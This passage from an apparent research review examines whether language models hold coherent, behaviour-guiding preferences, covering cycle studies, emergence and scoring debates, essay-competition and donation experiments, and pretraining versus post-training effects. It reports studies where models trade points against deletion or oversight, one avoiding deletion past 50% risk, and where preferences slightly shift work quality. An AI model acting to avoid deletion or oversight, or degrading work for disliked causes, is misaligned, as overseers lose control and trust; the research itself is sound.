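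The study gives little support to either side on cycles, because most models score so close to perfect that there is hardly any room for a trend. Capability doesn't seem to help on the harder test, but that test is about how the strength of a preference changes with the menu of options, so a model can fail it and still rank every pair of assets consistently.

### Points against deletion

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) reached the most negative conclusion. The researchers told eight models to maximise their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also had a stated cost, such as human oversight, a shutdown or a chance of deletion, rated from 0 to 10. In the sixth, a reward of free time for choosing 2 replaced the cost. None of the costs or rewards was carried out. The researchers collected 50 answers at each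 level and looked for an orderly change in choices as the cost or reward grew.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved roughly as a coherent agent might if it cared about both the points and the risk of deletion. It took the three points while the chance of deletion was low and stopped taking them once that chance reached 50%. But of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, Mikaelson and colleagues counted only 5 as showing meaningful coherence, and they classed 17 as weak trade-offs and 26 as no trade-off.

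A model that makes no trade-off can still have coherent preferences, however. In at least 14 of the 26 cases, the model's choices didn't vary at all across the eleven levels. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave constant answers in all six scenarios. An agent that cares only about points would always choose 3, which follows the instruction to maximise points, and a utility function can represent that preference. The result matters for the study's main concern, the possible welfare of AI systems, because it is evidence that many models don't weigh these threats against points, but it isn't evidence of cyclic preferences.

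The classification is also as demanding as strict monotonicity, which even a small reversal violates. GPT-4o's answers went from one extreme to the other as the risk of deletion rose, but Mikaelson and colleagues called the trade-off weak because the change wasn't orderly enough. With 50 answers per level, chance alone will produce some small reversals.

There is no consistent trend across model generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the level of the threat or reward in all six scenarios, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. Among OpenAI's models, the older GPT-4o responded in all six, but GPT-5's choices changed by no more than six percentage points in three of them, possibly because it followed the instruction more faithfully.

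One follow-up does count against a stable preference in GPT-4o. When the prompt said that this was the final round, the level of oversight at which the model stopped favouring the three points fell from 7.3 to 3.8. A model with a settled view of how many points a period of oversight was worth shouldn't have changed its choices so much in response to that sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. The researchers collected only ten answers per level for this version, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

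### Coarse rankings and fine distinctions

These findings conflict much less if greater capability improves coarse rankings more than fine ones. Stronger models may become very reliable at ranking a cure for a disease above a kayak, or an explanation above a product recommendation, without becoming much better at ranking strong and very strong happiness consistently relative to an alligator. This would explain why Wang and colleagues found a trend with ten broad types of question, while Ajayi and colleagues found no clear trend with neighbouring levels on a scale. It also fits the finding by Trhlik and colleagues that the broad order of outcomes stays the same when the writing task changes, while the order within a category often doesn't. Portfolios are an understandable exception, because a model can make fine distinctions between them by doing something close to calculation with the two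 numbers.

The choice of models could produce the same conflict. Wang and colleagues' sample spans a wide range of capability, and weak models have the most room to improve. Six of the 16 configurations in the ladder study come from the GPT-5.4 family, so a quirk in how OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Mini could account for much of the apparent lack of a trend. The studies also define capability differently. Higher general benchmark scores, more parameters and later release dates usually go together across the industry, but not within a family of distilled models.

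Running the ladders on Wang and colleagues' 20 models, with reasoning on and off where possible, and counting only the drops that cross 50% could distinguish these explanations. If full cycles became rarer as the index rose, the lack of a trend in the ladder study would seem to come from its models and strict scoring. If they didn't, the improvement found so far would be limited to choices between options that are easy to tell apart.

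## Does coherence appear suddenly or gradually?

Pierucci and colleagues write that phase transitions can "unlock" coherent preferences, which implies a threshold above which a model's previously inconsistent choices would fit a ranking. Nobody has yet shown that such a threshold exists. The idea comes from studies of abilities such as arithmetic, where researchers have argued for years about whether sudden improvements are real or result from how they score the answers.

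### Where the idea of a threshold comes from

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Scores stay close to chance until models reach some critical size, then rise well above chance. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion, did no better than chance at judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, later did better than chance.

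Pierucci and colleagues conclude that at critical scales models "suddenly develop coherent internal structures capable of goal-directed reasoning". This goes well beyond the evidence they cite from Wei and colleagues, who compared test scores. Some abilities may appear suddenly while others improve gradually, so a list of sudden ones can't establish whether preference coherence appears suddenly too.

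If coherence were emergent in this sense, small models would produce cycles in about 25% of triples, the same as choosing at random, and the rate would start to fall only at some critical size. Buchanan and Foster's results are evidence against a late threshold, since even their models with 8 billion parameters produced very few cycles when choosing between financial assets. If a threshold exists for these choices, most of the models they tested had already passed it. Harder choices, such as those between parrots and poverty, could still have a later threshold.

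### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*. If the digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises smoothly, *p*⁵ stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. (Digits aren't really independent, as the paper acknowledges, but the results roughly followed the formula.)

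"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When the same answers were rescored by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. Testing on more problems also showed that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums were slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or none.

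Some measures of preference coherence work the same way. In the strict test that Ajayi and colleagues use, a model fails a seven-rung ladder if there is a single dip. If each of the six steps is right independently with probability *q*, the pass rate is *q*⁶. Cycle rates are also nonlinear, though less so. With one answer per pair, the rate is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is now the chance that an answer fits the ranking, and it hardly falls as *q* first rises above 0.5. If the majority of 11 answers decides each pair, most of the fall comes early.

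| Probability *q* of getting each step or answer right | Ladders passed | Cycles, one answer per pair | Cycles, majority of 11 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 21% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 16% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 3 points to the ladder pass rate, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 27. Someone who saw only the pass rates might think that the model had suddenly become coherent at around 0.9. Someone who saw only the majority answers might put the change at around 0.7. Yet *q* rose steadily in both cases, and nothing special happened at either point. (Going from 0.9 to 0.99 does cut errors tenfold, which one could fairly call a big change, but it needn't be a sudden one.)

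Ajayi and colleagues found no clear rise with scale in the ladder study, so there is no jump for this to explain. But it could easily lead someone to misread a future jump, because at the study's average pass rate of about 60%, each extra percentage point of *q* adds about four points to the pass rate.

The choice of axis on a graph can have a similar effect. Mazeika and colleagues say that, across the same models, the fit of their utility functions rises steadily with model scale but the cycle rate falls sharply. They plot the cycle rate on a logarithmic axis, where a fall from 9% to 1% looks almost five times as large as a fall from 25% to 16%, although the second is slightly bigger in percentage points.

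### Some jumps survive better scoring

The 2023 paper didn't end the dispute. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but they thought this was at best part of the explanation. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, a 2024 paper on how models look up information in several steps, describes a task that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers, so no change of scoring would help a model with too few. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treated the suddenness of emergent abilities as disputed.

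Two later studies suggest that both sides were partly right. In the first, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on tasks such as addition. They compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting numbers and can also set the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that hadn't. The share that succeeded grew gradually with model size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily see a sudden jump, because one run happened to fail and the next succeeded. The two groups often remained distinct on a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method alone hadn't created them.

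Zhao and colleagues found the same split on the multiple-choice test MMLU. They randomly reinitialized the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the mixture, one group of copies scored close to 0% because they never learned to reply in the right format. The other group scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. With the same mixture, Qwen2.5 1.5B consistently scored about 25% or higher.

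Models also answer preference questions by choosing a letter, so a model that suddenly learned the format would suddenly look more coherent, even if its ranking of the options had hardly changed.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps within single training runs. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies, or checkpoints, of each model during training. In one task, the model had to continue a number sequence it had already seen once. The probability it gave to the correct next number stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed, but larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it.

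Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jump partly to 16 attention heads, components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. When they copied these heads' attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier model gained most of the improvement.

Single skills can appear suddenly, even on a continuous measure. It's less clear that a ranking of 500 outcomes would. Ranking them draws on many pieces of knowledge, and if a model acquires each piece at a different time, the ranking could improve smoothly even if each piece appears suddenly. Learning the answer format is a more plausible cause of a sudden jump, because every answer depends on it. Learning the ranking procedure that Pierucci and colleagues have in mind would be another, if models learn one.

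### What graphs of finished models can't show

The main preference studies compare finished models, which differ in training data, size and post-training. Any of these differences could cause a gap between two neighbouring points on a graph of coherence against MMLU scores, or against the capability index that Wang and colleagues use.

The reported correlations don't show whether coherence appears suddenly or gradually either. If models were spread evenly along the capability axis, and coherence jumped from one fixed level to another exactly halfway along, the correlation between capability and coherence would be about 0.87. A gradual rise with a little noise could give the same figure. The correlation of 0.76 in *Utility Engineering* is therefore consistent with either a jump or a gradual rise.

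Using MMLU as the horizontal axis adds another problem, because Wei and colleagues list MMLU as an emergent ability. If MMLU scores and coherence both jumped at the same model size, plotting one against the other could give a nearly straight line and hide both jumps. If coherence instead rose gradually among models too weak to beat guessing on MMLU, those models would all score about 25%, and the graph would show a false jump in coherence. Modern small models usually beat guessing, so this false jump would mainly affect results for the weakest ones.

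Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, reports that more capable models within a family have more coherent preferences, though across families the most capable models follow this trend less closely. But a family usually has only a few sizes, and developers may not train them all the same way.

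Even two models from the same pretraining run can differ widely in how decisive their preferences are. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* measured the decisiveness of fitted preferences in OLMo-3 32B, an open model that its developers turned into two assistants, Instruct and Think. On a scale from 0 to 100, Instruct scored 61.3 and Think 33.2. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since Think's chat format seems to have distorted another of the study's measures. Still, on a graph of finished models, a gap like this could easily be mistaken for a threshold at which coherence appears.

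### What would show a threshold

To find a threshold, researchers would need to test the same model at many closely spaced checkpoints during training. They would need a continuous measure of coherence, such as how closely a fitted ranking predicts the probabilities of held-out choices. They would also need several training runs with different random seeds, to tell whether a jump happens reliably or only in one run.

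If there is a real threshold, coherence should stay near chance for a long stretch and then rise within a few checkpoints in most runs. Researchers should also use the same format to ask questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. If the model becomes consistent on both kinds of question at the same time, it has probably only learned the format.

Repeating this with models of several sizes would distinguish sudden change during a model's training from sudden change as models get larger, which Pierucci and colleagues treat as the same. Forecasters mainly care about change with size. A model might become coherent abruptly during training while the coherence of finished models rises gradually with size, because larger models make the change earlier and more reliably.

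No published study appears to have tracked preference coherence through the pretraining of a single model. *Pre-training interventions* comes closest, measuring the decisiveness of OLMo-3 32B at three checkpoints in the training of the Instruct version and five in the training of the Think version, as a baseline for experiments on changing what models believe. All eight checkpoints come after post-training began, and there is only one run of each, so the study can't show when coherence first appeared.

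*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers far more checkpoints, 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but they come from different post-training recipes rather than successive points in one run. The reported scores also measure which political party a model favours, not how consistent its choices are.

The experiment looks feasible. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked the tendency to defer to the user across 85 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from pretraining to the finished assistants. Researchers could put preference questions to the same checkpoints.

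Getting multiple seeds is the harder part. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues used have ten seeds per size, but the largest has only 410 million parameters and may be too small to compare 500 outcomes sensibly. Training a much larger model ten times would be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues' method of resetting part of a trained model and continuing its training would cost less, but it can only show how the model relearns something, which may differ from how it first learned it.

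## Do the measured preferences guide what models do?

A language model's ranking of outcomes could be coherent, and might have arisen without being trained, yet amount only to a consistent way of answering questions. Similarly, a bookseller who has memorised the critics' star ratings can rank every novel in the shop consistently, but use that ranking only to advise customers and ignore it when choosing what to read himself. If models' rankings are like this, Pierucci and colleagues' worry about rankings that survive retraining would be much less serious.

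Models follow fairly coherent preferences when they have to carry out the task they pick, and their answers to open questions often match their top-ranked option. But in both cases, someone has asked the model to choose. A harder test is whether a model's preference for an outcome changes how well it does a different task.

### Better essays for a better cause

Zhou and Ackerman ran this test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They fitted a separate ranking for each model in each of four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, every outcome is a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 Buddhists. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and they almost always placed saving more lives above saving fewer of the same kind. Some of the content was odd, though. For five of the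 seven models, saving one person in Saudi Arabia was among the three lowest-ranked country outcomes.

A model can only show extra effort on a task where trying harder improves the result. Zhou and Ackerman first tried standard benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming, but even a strongly worded appeal for effort didn't raise the scores. They then looked for writing tasks where such an appeal did, and chose four: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, incident postmortems (reports on technical failures) and translations from Chinese to English.

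Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes, and could declare a tie. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and domain, for a total of 8,400 comparisons.

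The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Prompt compared with its alternative | Share of decided comparisons it won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort, against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
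| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeal for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome had a clear effect in none of them.

If preferred outcomes improve the writing at all, the average effect must be small. Only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons had a winner. So even if the true win rate were 53.6%, the top of the interval, the preferred outcome would have produced the better text in about 25% of all pairs and the worse text in about 21%.

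An effect limited to one task or one model is harder to rule out. For postmortems, the interval extends to 57.3%, above the 55.1% that the "world-class" prompt achieved on the same task. Each combination of model and task had about 138 decided comparisons, and after the correction for testing 28 combinations, a model would have needed to win around 64% of its comparisons to show a clear effect. The tests could easily have missed a model that wrote moderately better reports for its favourite causes.

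Wider gaps in utility didn't reliably increase the win rate. The 10% of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest rate, 57.3%, but this seems to come from the policy domain, where models wrote worse for policies they ranked very low, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, which was among the bottom three for most of the seven models. They didn't write better for their favourite policies than they did with no stated outcome.

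### Advice, refusals and a reading test

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger link, but mostly where the behaviour resembled the questionnaire. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed frontier models. Each model compared 72 potential donation recipients in pairs and separately ranked 36 of them. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

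The models then did two tasks without being told to act on their preferences. In new conversations, they advised a user on which of two recipients to give money to, and their advice correlated almost perfectly with their preferences (0.94 to 0.98). When they divided $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

This shows that a model's ranking can affect users. But asking which recipient a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one a user should support, and the advice agreed with the pairwise preferences even more closely than the two ways of measuring preferences agreed with each other. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to give its own view.

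The models also refused to give advice more often when it concerned recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. This test is less like the questionnaire, since refusing isn't choosing between two recipients. The refusals and the ranking could still have a common cause. For example, a model might both rank a controversial recipient low and decline to discuss it because post-training taught it to be careful with controversy.

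Slama and colleagues tested five models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where preferences should be irrelevant. They told the models that the user was in a competition and would donate any winnings to a named recipient. On 9,427 questions, two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they preferred. One of them was 88.9% accurate for the least preferred and 89.5% accurate for the most preferred. A third model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, though this result was statistically significant only on a second, smaller set of questions. The other two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy.

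The researchers found no significant effect on longer tasks, in which the models could search the web and run programs. But they compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, on 53 tasks from one benchmark and 16 from another, with five attempts each. That sample is far too small to detect a difference of less than one percentage point, like the one found on BoolQ.

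### Preferences inferred from decisions

A model's behaviour might follow consistent preferences that differ from the ones it states. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in medical decisions. They gave DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning) cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, the model estimated the probability *p* that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the patient as ill or well, or deferred the decision.

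The researchers assumed that the model attaches a cost to each kind of bad result, and chooses the option with the lowest expected cost:

- A diagnosis of illness costs (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP, where *c*_FP is the cost of a false alarm.
- A diagnosis of no illness costs *p* × *c*_FN, where *c*_FN is the cost of missing an illness.
- Deferring costs *c*_defer.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If *p*, the probability of illness, is 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 1.0 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If *p* is 0.6, the expected penalties are 0.4, 3.0 and 0.5, so it should diagnose the illness.

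Yamin and colleagues fitted these costs to each model's decisions, allowing for some noise, and also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often the model's decision had the lowest cost under each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own earlier probability estimate in the prompt and fitted new costs to the resulting decisions.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own estimate in the prompt |
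|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models often exaggerated how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, since the researchers scored these costs on the same decisions used to fit them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some areas, which a very low cost of deferral explains without much need for a coherent trade-off. Still, the 58-point gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is hard to explain this way alone.

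Models acted as if deferring were worse once the prompt included their own probability estimate. So although the 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning looks like ideal coherence, it reflects changed trade-offs. A model with a settled view of how bad a missed illness is shouldn't change its trade-offs when reminded of its own estimate. A model's decisions can therefore be very coherent under one prompt and follow different preferences under another.

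*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy in strategic games. When asked one-off preference questions, models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment than their moves in the games implied.

### Professed values and advice to strangers

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) compared the values ten models reported with the actions they recommended. The models completed a standard psychological questionnaire about ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, then answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts. In one post, a separated parent objects that their three-year-old will meet the father's new partner at the partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The model can suggest insisting on being consulted, meeting to revisit an earlier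 agreement, focusing on the child's fun or appealing to family traditions, and each option stands for a different value.

The correlation between professed values and chosen actions averaged only 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took the same tests. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting, though the "actions" are answers to multiple-choice questions.

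The figure for models is also imprecise, because each correlation rests on ten values. A correlation of 0.32 from ten points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Testing ten models helps little, because their choices of action were almost identical (0.99 to 1.00 for every pair).

The average person's choices also matched the models' almost exactly (0.99). The simplest explanation is that some options are better advice than others. Meeting to revisit the agreement, for example, is sensible whatever one values most. If so, the choices are better evidence about the options than about anyone's values. People have values that affect their lives, yet the gap is about as large in people, so it can't show that models have no values.

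The mismatch doesn't seem to come only from using questionnaires written for humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire of 300 statements about typical chatbot behaviour, such as flattery and needless refusals. The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions matched their behaviour on only one of the measured traits, wordiness. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found that models wrote dialogue that departed from their stated values even when they first reasoned explicitly about those values.

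### Why a preferred outcome might make no difference

Zhou and Ackerman's result has at least four possible explanations, and some are more reassuring than others.

The simplest explanation is that the models have no such preferences. On this view, a model asked to compare two outcomes works out which sounds better, and this process plays no part in anything else it does. The ranking should then predict what the model does only when its task is to compare things. Donation advice and the essay competition both fit this explanation. Slama and colleagues favour a milder version, in which models have picked up associations from their training data that give consistent rankings but have little other effect. Even then, the ranking would matter wherever a model's job is to compare things, for example if a hospital asked it which patients to treat first.

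The small effects on BoolQ are some evidence against the strict version, because answering a question about a passage doesn't involve comparing recipients. But the effects differed in direction between models, so they don't support a general link either.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence of a link in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion. In separate conversations, the models tended to choose and carry out the tasks they had rated higher. Ratings given before a task correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model. However, these comparisons are between different tasks, so a model that gives counting to a billion a low rating may be predicting that it will do it badly.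 Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

Researchers could also use probes to look inside the models. A probe might predict which tasks a model prefers only because it detects a subject the model prefers, such as mathematics. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggests testing for this by changing the context so that the model's preferences change. The probe should predict the new preferences if it tracks the model's evaluation of the tasks, but fail if it only detects their subject.

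A second explanation is that models have the preferences but don't believe the stakes are real. It would be reasonable to doubt that a good essay will save 1,000 Buddhists. But if disbelief fully explained the results, harmful outcomes in the same kind of competition should have had no effect either, and they made the writing worse. When the researchers let models reason before writing an essay, preferred outcomes still made no difference, and the models accepted the scenario in their reasoning much more often than they questioned it.

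A model taught in post-training not to help with bioweapons may react to the word whether or not it believes in the sponsor, so the harmful outcomes are weaker evidence of belief than they look. The BoolQ experiment is better evidence that disbelief doesn't explain the small effects, because the differences were under one percentage point even though a user's promise to donate prize money is fairly believable.

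Models might instead be working at full effort already, in which case no prompt should improve their work. The benchmark results fit this explanation. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, models solved 57.7% of problems when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5% when offered a dispreferred one and 57.3% when offered none. On the writing tasks, however, models had room to improve. The appeal for effort easily beat an otherwise identical prompt that offered funding for a children's hospital, but offering the models' preferred outcomes did no better than the hospital prompt (48.6%).

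The models may have taken the appeal mostly as an instruction about style. It made essays 17 words longer on average and postmortems 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. A model that was already trying its best to write a concise essay might also write a longer one in response to the appeal.

Comparing good outcomes raises a related problem. If effort has no downside for a model, it has no reason to try less hard to save one jellyfish than to save 1,000 people, because saving either is better than saving neither. It would write equally well for both even if it strongly preferred one. But it should then write better to save 1,000 people than when no outcome is stated, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of this.

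The last explanation is that post-training suppresses the link between preferences and behavior. Developers reward models for good work whatever cause it serves, so a model that wrote worse for causes it ranked low would have received less reward. Slama and colleagues also raise this possibility. This explanation predicts that preferences will have little effect when a user clearly wants good work, and more when several responses would be equally helpful. The contrast between essays and donation advice fits that prediction, but it also fits the idea that models have no preferences beyond their answers.

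Any suppression must be incomplete, because harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the writing, though post-training may well have created that reaction. If training does suppress the preferences' effect, models with less helpfulness training should show a stronger link between preferences and behaviour, but none of these experiments tested this. The difference matters for safety because suppressed preferences could start to influence behaviour in situations unlike those in training. If the models have no such preferences, a disturbing ranking is mostly a problem when someone asks a model to compare things. Repeating the essay competition with versions of one model that differ only in how much helpfulness training they received would help to distinguish these explanations.

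## Which stage of training does the structure come from?

Most studies of where a model's preferences come from measure their content, meaning which options the model prefers. Few measure their coherence, which could come from a different stage of training. For example, if post-training reversed a coherent ranking, it would change the content of the preferences without being the source of their coherence. Pretraining could also leave a model with strong but contradictory preferences that post-training then makes into a single ranking.

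The first large study can't show which stage the structure comes from, because it included no base models. These are awkward to test, since they continue text instead of answering questions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) avoids this problem by turning each question into the start of a sentence, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measuring the probability that the model gives to a particular animal as the next word. It averages over 50 such openings to limit the effect of any single wording. Researchers could do the same with pairs of outcomes, but the results would partly reflect the model's estimate of who is writing, and a page that starts with "My favorite animal is the" is quite likely to be by a child.

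### Love and freedom

Some of the best evidence on pretraining comes from reward models, which score answers during preference fine-tuning. Developers usually make one by retraining an existing language model to output a score instead of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model had scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one had scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference comparisons.

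To test whether this went beyond two words, the researchers used a list of 263 words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. If the reward models had simply favoured the words their base models use most, they would have favoured the same words in both cases.

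Christian and colleagues found the same split in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B when they compared the probabilities the models assign to 82 of the nouns as answers. The split therefore predates post-training. It doesn't necessarily come from the pretraining text, though, since Google's and Meta's base models also differ in design.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of these two models, using the same settings and comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early on, stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. They also used samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, and estimate that closing the gap takes roughly 100,000 or more. For reward models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba,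 even 100,000 weren't enough to close the gap with either of the other two. These runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters, a method called low-rank adaptation, so training all the parameters might need less data.

None of this measures coherence, since a reward model's scores for one prompt can't form a cycle, whatever the model has learned. A preference for words about friendship is also much narrower than a ranking of 500 outcomes. But the result does weaken an argument for post-training as the source of models' rankings. If assistants disagree about moral dilemmas, the disagreement could come from their different base models as well as from their developers' different post-training.

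The gap between "Love" and "Freedom" appeared in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and it generally widened as the models got larger. This seems to contradict the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that stronger models' rankings converge. The score the researchers used makes the widening hard to interpret, however. If Gemma gives a word probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, the score is

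½(*p* + *q*) × (ln *q* − ln *p*)

If Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 50% and Gemma gives it 5%, the score is about 0.63. If the probabilities were 25% and 2.5%, Llama would still be ten times as likely as Gemma to give that answer, but the score would be only 0.32. Larger models may concentrate more probability on their favourite answers, which would widen the measured gap even if their leanings hadn't moved further apart. The result also covers only one question.

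### Comparing a base model with its assistant

A more direct way to separate the stages is to ask a base model and the assistant built from it the same questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, did this for Qwen2.5-32B in an exploratory appendix to a study of ten assistants. Their prompts set two values against each other, such as power and universalism, which here means concern for all people and for nature. In that example, an upstream country plans a project that would secure its dominance over the region and devastate downstream countries' ecosystems. GPT-4o then rated the replies.

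The base model was already more supportive of some values than others. GPT-4o rated replies to prompts that invited criticism of a value, on a scale from −2 (critical) to +2 (supportive). The base model averaged +0.15 for universalism and −0.67 for power, while the assistant averaged +0.58 and −1.35. Post-training seems to have widened the difference from 0.82 points to 1.93.

The two versions behaved very differently under pressure, when the prompt required an immediate, binding choice, ruled out compromise and warned of mass casualties. The table shows how much each value's priority changed compared with the same dilemma without the pressure.

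| Value | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

Four of the five shifts changed direction. One possible reason is that a base model continues a prompt full of impending catastrophe as if it were a thriller. The figures would then reflect the genre more than the model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison preliminary because it covers one pair of models, and say that it doesn't establish a causal account of pretraining or instruction tuning. The comparison also concerns how the content of answers changes with context, so a model could show all of these shifts whether or not its preferences contain cycles.

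*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) compared base models and assistants from several families on another kind of conflict, between a local custom and what someone would personally like to do. For instance, a guest might be expected to take off their shoes but feel uncomfortable doing so. Post-training moved Llama 3.1 8B strongly towards favouring the personal preference and Qwen3 4B slightly the same way, but it moved DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B towards following the custom.

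On this trade-off at least, post-training pushed models in different directions, which is some evidence against the idea that stronger models' rankings converge because developers all train for much the same assistant. These are small models, though, and "be helpful" is ambiguous when a custom and a person's wishes conflict. Developers' goals may well be more similar on whether a cure for a disease is better than a kayak.

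### Training on a controlled mixture of opinions

Comparing finished models doesn't show which part of post-training made the difference, because developers rarely publish all of their data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* avoids this problem by starting from three base models and controlling the training data. The researchers took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and wrote 25 reworded versions of each question used for training. They built 11 datasets in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

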